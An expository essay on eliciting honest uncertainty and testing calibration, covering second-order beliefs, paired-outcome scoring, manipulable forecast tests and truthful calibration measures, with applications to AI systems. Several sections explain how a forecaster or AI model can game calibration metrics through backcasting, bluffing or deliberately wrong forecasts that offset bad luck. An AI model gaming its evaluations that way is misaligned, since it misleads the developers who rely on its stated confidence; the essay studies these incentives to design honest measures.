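Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair. A second coin comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, in equal numbers. The forecaster should give heads a 50% chance for either coin. But if each coin then lands heads in nine of ten flips, the forecaster should still say 50% for the first coin but about 83% for the second.

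Statisticians call the randomness of the toss aleatoric uncertainty and the forecaster's ignorance of the coin's bias epistemic uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a model estimates a 50% chance that a patient's bone needs a cast. The X-ray might be ambiguous, so that half of such patients need one, or it might show a clear case that the model can't classify. In the second situation, it would make sense to ask a doctor who can.

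A forecaster could describe both kinds of uncertainty by reporting a second-order belief, which gives a probability to each possible bias of the coin. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could make it best to report such a belief honestly, and concluded that none could. The reason is short. Let m be the forecaster's average probability of heads across all the possible biases. If the forecaster makes a report R, the expected loss on the next toss is

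m × (loss of R if heads) + (1 − m) × (loss of R if tails).

The second-order belief affects the expected loss only through m, which is 1/2 for both coins, so each report has the same expected loss for both. If "certainly fair" is the single best report for the first coin, it is also the single best report for the second, where it is dishonest.

This rules out strictly proper losses but not weakly proper ones. Under a Brier score that depends only on m, no report has a better expected score than an honest second-order report, but any other report with the same m does equally well. The theorem that Bengs and colleagues state for finite sets of outcomes is too strong, because it appears to rule out some weakly proper losses as well. With two outcomes, this Brier score is a counterexample.

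Losses designed for second-order reports can reward a learner for pretending to be certain. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common method, which averages an ordinary loss over the probabilities in the report. Under the Brier score, an honest report on the factory coin has an average loss of 1/3, while "certainly fair" has a loss of only 1/4. The best report is also the same after one head and one tail as after a thousand of each, so it doesn't reflect how much data the learner has.

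Developers often add a penalty for reports that are too confident. This stops the learner from claiming certainty, but the strength of the penalty then helps determine how uncertain the learner appears. With the right penalty, the best report is the one Bayes' rule gives from a starting belief the developer chose. That report may be useful, but it isn't the same as the learner revealing its own uncertainty, a problem that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) summarises as "What can't be learned can't be priced".

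The result matters less for questions with a settled answer. If a model gives a 50% chance that a historical treaty was signed in May, the date isn't random, so the 50% must come entirely from ignorance, and an ordinary proper score is enough to elicit it.

But language models also choose among many ways of wording an answer, which brings the problem back. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) gives the example of asking for digit 5641 of π. A model trained to imitate people might give "That is 7" a low probability either because it doesn't know the digit or because people could also reply that the digit is odd, and the probability alone doesn't show which.

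### Scoring two outcomes together

The two coins become distinguishable if the forecaster has to predict a pair of tosses. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4. For the factory coin, the probability is the average of p² over all biases p between 0 and 1, which is 1/3:

| Coin | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
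| From the factory | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Under a strictly proper score for the four outcomes, pretending that the factory coin is fair now worsens the expected score. With a Brier score that sums the squared errors for all four, it raises the expected loss by 1/36, or about 0.03, per pair.

*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) studied losses that compare one report with several independent outcomes. These losses make the variance elicitable with a single report. Half the squared difference between two independent outcomes equals the variance in expectation, so the designer can score the report by its squared error against that quantity. Osband's argument against eliciting the variance with a single report doesn't apply here, because drawing two outcomes from a mixture of two beliefs isn't the same as choosing one of the beliefs and drawing both outcomes from it. *Multi-Observation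 Regression* (2018) applies the same idea to fitting models to data.

*Elicitability* (2025) generalizes this result. A designer can elicit the average of a second-order belief from one outcome, and also its variance from two independent outcomes. With more outcomes, the designer can approximate the belief's full shape.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, using the ordinary logarithmic score. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it before predicting the second. If it already knows how likely each answer is, seeing one tells it nothing new. If it doesn't, it should change its prediction, and the size of the change shows how much it didn't know. The measure for an answer is

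P(first answer) × [P(same answer again, having seen the first) − P(first answer)].

For the fair coin, the bracket is zero. For the factory coin, one head raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so the measure is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. This is the variance of a bias that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it correctly reports both the average probability and how much the real probabilities vary among the cases it can't tell apart. On ambiguous images, their method estimated the model's ignorance better than several existing methods. It also reliably detected false statements in a synthetic language task and unsafe actions in a navigation task, although the training data contained no such errors.

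Ahdritz and colleagues extended this from pairs to any number of outcomes. They showed that k outcomes reveal approximately the first k moments of the distribution of probabilities (its mean, its mean square and so on). Two outcomes are enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty if both are measured with the Brier score. More outcomes reveal more of the distribution, but one of their methods needs an amount of data that grows roughly as the number of possible labels to the power k. With ten labels, going from two opinions per image to four would take about 100 times as many images.

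Some pairs of outcomes can't be collected. For example, nobody can run a patient's illness twice to see whether they recover each time. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that this limit is unavoidable for cases that a model can't tell apart. Two doctors can read the same X-ray, but their opinions may not be a good substitute for the outcome. If both learned the same mistaken rule, they will always agree, and a model trained on their answers will look knowledgeable because it can predict those answers. Pairs are easier to collect when one language model learns from another, because the developer can sample the teacher model's answers as often as needed.

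### Ranges of probabilities

Some forecasters may have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. A meteorologist with conflicting data might only be willing to say that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Unlike a second-order belief, this range doesn't indicate which probabilities inside it are more plausible. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for such imprecise probabilities.

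Singh, Chau and Muandet proved a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025). They call a score proper if an honest range does at least as well as any other report according to every probability in the range. Consider a forecaster who knows nothing and whose range for rain is therefore 0–100%. This range includes certain rain and certain sunshine, so the report "0–100%" must score at least as well as "70%" whatever the weather. But a forecaster who believes exactly 70% must expect "70%" to score at least as well as "0–100%". Both can be true only if the two reports always get the same score. The same argument works for every report short of certainty, so the score can't reward anyone for choosing one range over another.

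The philosopher James Joyce holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the 2012 theorem to argue that these two positions are incompatible.

Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose this user announces in advance that they will convert any range to its midpoint, and pays the forecaster according to how well the resulting decision turns out. The forecaster then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to report 50–70% rather than 60%. If the user instead picks a point in the range at random after seeing the report, both ends matter, and the honest range becomes the single best report. This works only if the forecaster judges their own prospects by the same random draw. A forecaster who always considers the worst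 case might still prefer a different report.

We could instead keep an ordinary proper score and ask for every forecast the meteorologist would be willing to make. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that this recovers the meteorologist's whole set of probabilities if they accept any forecast that is best according to at least one of them. But the score doesn't reward them for giving a complete list. And if they instead choose the forecast with the best worst-case expected score across their range, the Brier score draws out only the number in that range closest to 50%, so someone with a range of 60–80% would say 60%.

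### Risk and outside stakes

The results so far assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, which is often untrue of people paid in money. Suppose a forecaster receives £100 minus £100 times the Brier loss, has no other money, and benefits in proportion to the square root of the payment. If they believe there is a 70% chance of rain, their best report is about 65%. Reporting 65% rather than 70% lowers the average payment slightly but makes the payments for wet and dry days more equal.

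The designer can fix this by paying in lottery tickets. A forecaster with a Brier loss of 0.09 gets a 91% chance of winning a fixed prize, and one with a loss of 0.49 gets a 51% chance. The forecaster can only win or not win, so their attitude to risk no longer matters and honesty maximises their chance of winning. This requires people to treat probabilities consistently, for example by valuing a rise from 50% to 51% as much as a rise from 99% to 100%.

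Lottery tickets don't help if the forecaster has a stake in the weather. Suppose the forecaster also runs a market stall that earns nothing when it rains, so that a small payment is worth twice as much to them on a wet day. The Brier score then works partly as insurance. With a belief of 70%, their best report is

(0.7 × 2) / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 82%.

A lottery prize would cause the same distortion, because it would also be worth more on a wet day. Someone with no stall who believed the chance of rain was 82% would make the same report, and would respond the same way to any other scheme of small payments. The belief and the value of money affect the forecaster's choices only through their product, so no such scheme can separate them unless the designer knows about the stall. Karni and Safra proved an impossibility theorem about this problem in 1995. Schervish and colleagues point out that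 the choice of currency can also matter, because an event that changes the exchange rate changes what the payment is worth.

Most of this doesn't apply to an AI system trained to maximise its expected reward. A reward of 2 counts exactly twice as much as a reward of 1, so lottery payments have nothing to correct. If the system also earned a fixed bonus whenever it rained, the bonus would leave the best forecast unchanged, because the forecast can't affect it. (A reward that depends on the forecast itself, such as approval for sounding confident, is another matter.)

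The way a developer runs the training can still introduce the same distortions. Suppose the developer compares two models on one question and keeps whichever has the lower Brier loss. If the event has a 70% chance, a model that reports 100% has a 70% chance of beating one that honestly reports 70%. The incentive to gamble largely disappears if the developer compares total losses over many independent questions. With 100 such questions, the honest model would almost always win.

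Incomplete records can distort a model's reports even when the developer uses a strictly proper score. Suppose a model predicts whether software will fail, and the developer's logs capture every failure but only half of the cases where nothing went wrong. Failures then carry twice the weight they should relative to uneventful cases, so a model that would honestly report a 70% chance of failure is trained to report 82%. The developer can fix this by giving each recorded uneventful case double weight, but not by collecting more logs of the same kind.

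## Can a test of past forecasts tell a forecaster who knows from one who bluffs?

A client who can't tell what a weather forecaster believes can still check the forecaster's record, for example by checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that forecasters whose probabilities are consistent with one another always expect to pass this check, but they may be wrong. Dawid doubted that any forecasting method could pass however the weather turned out, and in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes proved that no deterministic method could.

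### The rainmaker

Dawid gave an especially simple version of the proof the same year. In it, a rainmaker controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the method is deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same forecast, the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 30% is then always followed by rain, an error of 70 percentage points, and a forecast of 60% is always followed by dry weather, an error of 60. The forecaster does best by always saying 50%, but then it never rains and every forecast is off by 50 points. The average error is therefore at least 50 points, however long the record.

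Even a very crude check reveals this failure. Belot considers one that only separates forecasts of at least a 50% chance of rain from lower ones. In this case, every day in the first group is dry and every day in the second is wet.

The rainmaker's advantage comes from knowing the forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra let the forecaster choose partly at random and had the rainmaker decide the weather before seeing which forecast was chosen. They proved that the forecaster can then be almost sure of becoming calibrated, whatever the rainmaker does. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

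Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple way to do it. Suppose the forecaster only uses multiples of 10%. For each one, they keep track of the surplus, which is the number of wet days that followed it minus the number there should have been. If six of the ten days with a 40% forecast were wet, the surplus at 40% is 6 − 4 = 2. If five of the twelve days with a 50% forecast were wet, the surplus at 50% is 5 − 6 = −1. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would increase the surplus at 40% but reduce the shortfall at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. Let a be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying each surplus by today's error, and weighting by the probabilities, gives

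(1/3) × 2 × (a − 0.4) + (2/3) × (−1) × (a − 0.5) ≈ 0.07.

This is how much today is expected to worsen the record, and it doesn't depend on the weather because a cancels out. It shrinks as the forecasts are spaced more closely. The forecaster can always find either a forecast with no surplus or two neighbouring forecasts whose surpluses have opposite signs, because the surplus can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%.

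A forecaster can build a good record by randomising, without predicting anything. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects past errors. Hart proved that some randomised method can bring the expected average error down to ten points within 1,000 days, and to five points within 8,000.

### Treating nearby forecasts alike

A deterministic forecaster can also pass the test if the client smooths it by grouping nearby forecasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example in which it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. An ordinary calibration test scores the two forecasts separately, so the average error is about 33 points. A smoothed test combines them, which gives 90 wet days out of 300, or exactly 30%.

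The forecaster can pass the smoothed test against Dawid's rainmaker by alternating between 50.01% and 49.99%, because half the days are then wet and every forecast is close to 50%. Foster and Hart proved that some deterministic method passes this test against every rainmaker, even one who sees each forecast in advance. Kakade and Foster had already proved a similar result in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008), and showed that random rounding makes such forecasts pass the ordinary test. For example, someone who hears a forecast of 86.06% could round it to 87% with probability 0.06 and to 86% otherwise.

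Smoothing makes forecasts less useful to people who act on them. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Foster and Hart argue that little is lost if people change their behaviour gradually around the threshold, since they are nearly indifferent there. Smoothed forecasts can also be hard to compute. Hazan and Kakade showed in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that an efficient method for events with many possible outcomes would also make it easy to find approximate equilibria in two-player games, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

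### Passing without knowledge

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. The client can catch some of these forecasters by also checking calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but it fails if the client looks only at days that follow two dry ones. However, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe a later result that a randomised forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

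Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem affects far more than calibration tests. Suppose the client decides after a fixed number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the weather turns out to be.

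The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker who wants the forecaster to fail. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, they could report the probabilities it implies and pass as an honest expert would. The rainmaker gains nothing by choosing among several plans at random, because that is another plan with its own probabilities. So the forecaster has a good reply to every plan. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 and Fan later extended, then implies that a forecaster who knows only the test can use a single randomised method that does equally well against every plan.

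In a one-day test, the client passes the forecaster if it rains after a forecast of at least 50%, or stays dry after a lower one. An honest expert passes at least half the time, and exactly half when rain is as likely as not. A bluffer who tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% also passes half the time, whatever the weather. The client could instead require at least 60 correct calls in 100 days, but if rain really were a daily coin toss, honest experts would pass only about 3% of the time. The bluffer benefits because the client wants a test that honest experts can pass even when rain is unpredictable.

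Keeping the test secret doesn't help. Foster and Vohra point out that choosing at random among tests that are fair to honest experts is itself a fair test, so Sandroni's theorem applies to it too.

Waiting longer doesn't expose a bluffer either. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) studies tests that can reject a forecaster on any day but never have to declare a pass. A bluffer can still survive if the decision to reject depends only on the forecasting method up to that day. *Many Inspections Are Manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) allows the verdict to depend on an infinite record of next-day forecasts. Bluffers can still pass every such test that meets a mild mathematical condition. Shmaya constructs an exception, but it relies on the axiom of choice, so it isn't a practical procedure.

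### Ways to catch a bluffer

The client can ask for more than a daily forecast. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) considered experts who must state a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of rain after every possible history. As Foster and Vohra explain the idea, each theory gets a signature, a set of weather sequences that is certain to contain the outcome if the theory is right but has a positive probability under very few other theories. The client rejects the theory if the weather falls outside its signature. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that honest experts can reliably pass and bluffers can't, but the test can take an extremely long time to expose a bluffer. An evaluator with a copy of an AI model could at least ask what it would have forecast after histories that never happened, which would be hard to do with a human expert.

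Another option is to compare the proper scores of experts who forecast the same days. One expert's score doesn't show on its own whether they are well informed. An average Brier loss of 0.21 could come from an expert who correctly gives a 70% chance of rain every day, or from someone who says 54% every day in a place where it always rains. Suppose instead that an expert correctly gives a 90% or 10% chance of rain each day, while a rival always says 50%. If the likelier outcome happens on 18 days out of 20, the expert will have assigned the observed weather about 1,570 times the probability that the rival did.

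Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that a bluffer can pass this kind of comparison with an informed expert only by making similar forecasts. The bluffer is also unlikely to win by luck, because if the expert's probabilities are right, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever favours the bluffer by 100 to 1 is at most 1%. However, this protection depends on one of the experts being informed. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if none of the experts is informed, they can all pass with false forecasts, without coordinating.

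Payments can also discourage bluffers from applying. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that contracts based on verifying a theory can't separate informed experts from uninformed ones, but some contracts based on refuting it can. Suppose the client charges a small entry fee and then pays the forecaster £1,000 × (0.25 − Brier loss) each day, with the forecaster paying the client if the amount is negative. An expert who knows each day whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10% expects to earn £160 a day. A bluffer can't be sure of covering the fee, because if the chance of rain is 50% every day, no forecast has an expected loss below 0.25. A cautious bluffer would therefore stay away, but an honest expert who knows that the chance is 50% every day would stay away too.

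### Limits on computing power

Sandroni's theorem also puts no limit on how much computation the bluffer needs. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) uses this to build a test based on factoring. Wet and dry days stand for binary digits, which might spell out the number 221 followed by its prime factors, 17 and 13. If the correct factors appear, the client fails any forecaster who, once the number was known, gave those factors a probability below ε. An honest expert rarely fails, because events with a true probability below ε rarely happen. A bluffer has to be able to pass on any sequence, so they must give a reasonable probability to the correct factors of any number. Anyone could then factor large numbers by repeatedly sampling from the bluffer's forecasts.

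This test works only if there is no efficient method of factoring whole numbers, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length. A second test works only if there is no efficient method of solving PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A third test needs no unproven assumption, but the client has to do more computation than the forecaster.

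Both assumptions survive the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Fortnow and Vohra's tests don't rely on the hypothesis. The running time of the best known factoring methods on ordinary computers grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, so Foster and Vohra go too far when they suggest that the factoring test forces a bluffer to do exponential work. The PSPACE test has the safer assumption, because a large quantum computer could factor efficiently.

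Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting. That seems too strong, because their tests rely on sequences that encode hard problems to catch bluffers, and ordinary weather is unlikely to produce such sequences. Backcasting takes only simple arithmetic, so limits on computing power don't make an ordinary calibration test any harder to pass.

### An AI system's record

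Developers usually measure an AI system's calibration on held-out questions, whose answers they kept out of its training. A system that doesn't learn the answers during the test can't use backcasting. Drawing the questions independently at random from a fixed pool also blocks Sandroni's argument, which needs a rainmaker who can mix plans freely. For example, the rainmaker could toss a coin to decide whether every answer is yes or every answer is no. Someone who had to make all their forecasts in advance couldn't be calibrated in both cases, but independent draws from one pool rule out this kind of plan.

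Random sampling also lets us use the record to estimate accuracy on new questions from the same pool. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence and 700 are right, its accuracy on similar answers across the pool is probably between 67% and 73%. We can't make this kind of estimate about a backcaster's future forecasts from its past record.

This assurance doesn't extend to questions from elsewhere. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 9,000 right. Someone could collect the 1,000 questions it got wrong and ask only those. If the model gives the same answers each time, it will be 90% confident and wrong on every one. The rainmaker exploited the forecaster's method in much the same way.

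A good record on random questions shows that people can take the stated probabilities at face value. Foster and Hart (2026) proved in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration under the Brier score implies calibration under every bounded proper score. So whatever their goals, people who act on calibrated forecasts couldn't have done noticeably better, on average, by consistently responding differently to any given forecast.

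A well-calibrated model may still know very little. On a four-option quiz with the answers in random order, a model could ignore the questions, pick any option and report 25% confidence, and it would be perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where wet and dry days alternate. One correctly gives a 100% or 0% chance of rain each day, and the other always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier losses are 0 and 0.25. The Brier loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement, which is lower when the forecasts better separate wet days from dry ones. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model knows should therefore report both terms.

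A good record also doesn't show that the model is honest. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the developer can add a program that replaces "90%" with "70%". Its 70% forecasts will then be calibrated on new questions from the same pool, even if the model still believes 90%.

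## Can a calibration measure make honesty exactly optimal?

A good calibration record doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest, but honesty might still be the best way to earn one. Whether it is depends on how the evaluator measures calibration.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups together all the events that received the same forecast and finds the gap between that forecast and the share of those events that happened. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. Here is an example covering 100 days:

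| Forecast of rain | Days | Wet days | Share wet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 14 | 28% | 8 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 percentage points.

### Repairing bad luck

Suppose a forecaster has to predict 300 events and knows their real probabilities. The first 100 are tosses of a fair coin, the next 100 are certain not to happen, and the last 100 are certain to happen. An honest forecaster says 50% for each toss, then 0%, then 100%. If the coin lands heads 54 times, the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency of heads is four points. The tosses are a third of the forecasts and the rest have no error, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 1.3 points, which is about average for an honest forecaster in this setup.

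In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, a dishonest forecaster can get the ECE down to zero. After seeing 54 heads in 100 tosses, they say 50% for eight events they know won't happen. The 50% group then contains 108 events, of which 54 happened. With only 46 heads, they would instead say 50% for eight events they know will happen. This trick always works, but it requires forecasts that the forecaster knows are wrong by 50 points.

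ECE can reward dishonesty even if the forecaster never sees an outcome. Suppose every event has a slightly different probability, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each honest forecast is then in a group of its own, and because its event either happens or doesn't, the gap between forecast and outcome is at least 33 percentage points. A forecaster who always says 50% puts all the events into one group, and their error shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. More generally, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, under the usual calibration measures, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

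Developers usually group similar forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that spreading honest forecasts over more bins leaves fewer events in each, so luck has a larger effect. A forecaster who fills ten bins equally gets about three times as much error from luck as one who puts every forecast in a single bin.

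### Why a proper score isn't enough

Under the Brier score, a forecaster gains nothing by using false forecasts to repair past calibration errors, because each false forecast of 50% adds 0.25 to the total loss. But the Brier score isn't complete, because even a calibrated forecaster loses points to chance, such as 0.25 for each toss of a fair coin. A miscalibrated forecaster who says 90% for events with an 80% chance loses only 0.17 on average.

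An evaluator might try to subtract the part of the loss that comes from chance, which is p(1 − p). They don't know p, so they would have to use the report r instead, subtracting r(1 − r). A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a loss of zero from an honest report. But a report of 60% would have an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.02, so the forecaster could lower their expected loss by hedging towards 50%.

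No other way of scoring forecasts one at a time would work either. Suppose a score is never negative, and people who honestly say 75% lose almost nothing on average. Both outcomes are fairly likely, so a report of 75% must lose little whether or not the event happens. Someone who believes 50% could therefore also say 75% and lose little. If honesty is best for them, a report of 50% must do at least as well, so it must also lose little with either outcome. But then someone who says 50% for events with a 75% chance also loses little, so the score doesn't detect an obvious error.

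A calibration measure avoids this by scoring the whole record, so that good and bad luck can cancel out. But this also lets a forecaster cancel out bad luck on purpose.

### The impossibility theorem

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no measure can fully prevent this when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. They consider yes-or-no events and a forecaster who knows the real probabilities. The theorem says that no calibration measure has all three of these properties:

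- It is complete, so the expected error of calibrated forecasts goes to zero as the record gets longer.
- It is sound, so the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts doesn't go to zero.
- It is exactly truthful, so no strategy ever has a lower expected error than honest forecasting.

The first two properties concern records whose forecast-outcome pairs are drawn independently from the same source. The theorem holds even if honesty must be optimal only when the events are independent.

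The idea is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose the first ten events are coin tosses landing heads, and the next ten events are certain to happen. All ten tosses land tails with probability 1/1,024. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 50% for events that never happened, followed by ten correct forecasts of 100%, which gives an ECE of 25 points. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% instead, half of the 20 events with that forecast happen, and the ECE is zero. Lying only after ten tails therefore lowers the forecaster's expected ECE by 25/1,024, or about 0.024 points.

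ECE also rewards much more common repairs. But the same rare lie lowers the expected error under any measure that assigns a lower error to the second record than to the first. We would expect a complete and sound measure to rank the records this way when they are long.

An evaluator might try to prevent this by taking the order of the forecasts into account, for example by examining each stretch of ten separately. Gokul and colleagues rule this out with a hybrid argument, which gradually turns one kind of record into another. In both kinds, a coin toss decides whether each event happens. In the calibrated kind, the forecast is always 50%. In the miscalibrated kind, the forecast is 50% if the event doesn't happen and 100% if it does, so events with a 50% forecast never happen. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated kind a higher expected error.

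Now replace the calibrated forecasts with miscalibrated ones, one at a time from the start. The expected error is higher at the end, so it must rise at some step. Here are the results for ECE with four events:

| Forecasts replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ECE (points) | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 25.0 |

The last replacement matters only if the fourth event happens, when it changes the fourth forecast from 50% to 100%. This raises the average error, so it must raise the error after at least one history. For example, if the first three forecasts were 50% and none of those events happened, the ECE is 25 points with a fourth forecast of 50% and 37.5 points with one of 100%.

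A forecaster predicts three coin tosses and then an event that is certain to happen. If all three tosses come up tails, which has a 1 in 8 chance, the forecaster scores better by lying and saying 50% for the certain event.

The construction works for every complete and sound measure. We find the step where the error rises and a history that precedes the rise. We then make each event forecast at 50% in that history a coin toss and each event forecast at 100% a certainty. The next event is also certain, and any later ones are coin tosses. An honest forecaster will sometimes produce exactly this history, and can then lower their expected error by saying 50% for the certain event.

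The guaranteed gain is tiny. For T forecasts, it is 2^(2−T)/T times the difference between the expected errors of the two kinds of record, or about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference for 100 forecasts. Gokul and colleagues get a better bound by using events with less than a 50% chance, which shows that the largest possible gain eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, such as 0.99^T. But such a gain can still be negligible, so the theorem doesn't show that every measure creates a practical incentive to lie.

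The completeness and soundness conditions of Haghtalab and colleagues are weaker, because they mostly concern people who give the same forecast every time. Gokul and colleagues prove that these conditions are also incompatible with exact truthfulness if honesty must also be optimal for correlated events. They extend the argument about single scores to whole records by splitting off one forecast at a time. If every event has a 75% chance, someone who always says 50% can have at most three times the expected error of someone who always says 75%, however long the record. So if the honest forecaster's error vanishes as the record grows, the dishonest forecaster's error does too. They also report that Dewasurendra independently proved closely related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts.

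### Measures that are almost truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues weaken the incentive to make repairs by measuring calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts. The evaluator includes each forecast with probability 1/2 and averages the error over all possible subsets.

To see why this helps, suppose there are 100 rounds, each with a coin toss, then an event that won't happen, then one that will. An honest forecaster's 50% group is typically off by about five events. A dishonest forecaster can reduce that error to zero by also saying 50%, in each round, for whichever of the two certain events offsets the toss. Under random selection, however, the evaluator will often include a toss without the event that offsets it, or that event without the toss. The selected forecasts in the 50% group are then typically off by about 3.5 events for both forecasters, so the dishonest one gains essentially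 nothing.

The full measure also treats nearby forecasts alike, as smooth calibration does. It is complete and sound by the weaker definitions. An honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest possible, even when events are correlated. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) uses random selection in a measure that also protects people who act on the forecasts.

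A constant multiple can still leave a substantial incentive to lie. If the multiple were three, a dishonest forecaster might be able to cut their error by two thirds. Bluffers can also go undetected, because Haghtalab and colleagues found a method that keeps average error low over a long record whatever happens.

Gokul and colleagues get much closer to exact truthfulness with a measure of the form

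max(calibration error − τ, 0) + λ × average Brier loss.

In a long record, the threshold τ is many times larger than the error that chance normally causes, so an honest forecaster almost never has anything to repair. The possible gain from lying is therefore very small in absolute terms, but if the honest error is also very small, the gain could still be large relative to it. The Brier term prevents this by adding a penalty for the unavoidable randomness of the events to every forecaster's score. Both τ and λ shrink as the record gets longer, so the measure remains complete and sound.

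With smooth calibration error, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−Ω(T^(1−ε))) times the lowest possible. Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1, and Ω(T^(1−ε)) grows at least in proportion to T^(1−ε). The excess above 1 shrinks almost exponentially as T grows, which is close to the best that the impossibility theorem allows.

For kernel calibration error, which also treats similar forecasts similarly, the paper gives explicit constants. With 10,000 forecasts and τ = λ = 0.1, the error from honest reporting is within 0.004% of the lowest possible. The same bounds imply that lying can lower the error only if the root-mean-square difference between the forecasts and the honest ones is at most about 0.3 percentage points. A forecaster could still tell an occasional large lie, but not many.

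The threshold also hides real miscalibration. Someone who says 70% for 10,000 events that each have a 62% chance has a calibration error of about 0.08, which is below the threshold. Their only penalty is the roughly 0.0006 added by the Brier term. The evaluator can lower the threshold, but this makes repairs more worthwhile.

### Forecasts made all at once

Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster makes every forecast before seeing any outcomes and the events are independent. Hartline and colleagues call this the batch setting, and their measure for it is the averaged two-bin calibration error. For each possible boundary between 0% and 100%, the evaluator separates the forecasts below it from the rest. In each bin, they add up the differences between the forecasts and the outcomes and square the total. They then add the two squares, divide by T², and average the results over all boundaries.

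With two bins, the evaluator can detect errors that would cancel out in a single bin. Suppose a forecaster says 30% for events with a 40% chance and 70% for an equal number of events with a 60% chance. The forecasts are right on average, but any boundary between 30% and 70% puts the two kinds of error in separate bins.

The measure is truthful because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. If the real probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected error is

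(error if each outcome is replaced by its real probability) + (sum of all p(1 − p))/T².

The second term is the contribution of luck. It is the same however the forecasts fall into bins, so a forecaster can't reduce it by choosing different reports, though they can with ECE. The first term is zero for honest forecasts, so honesty is optimal. The luck term is at most 1/(4T), so it approaches zero as the record grows, and the measure is complete.

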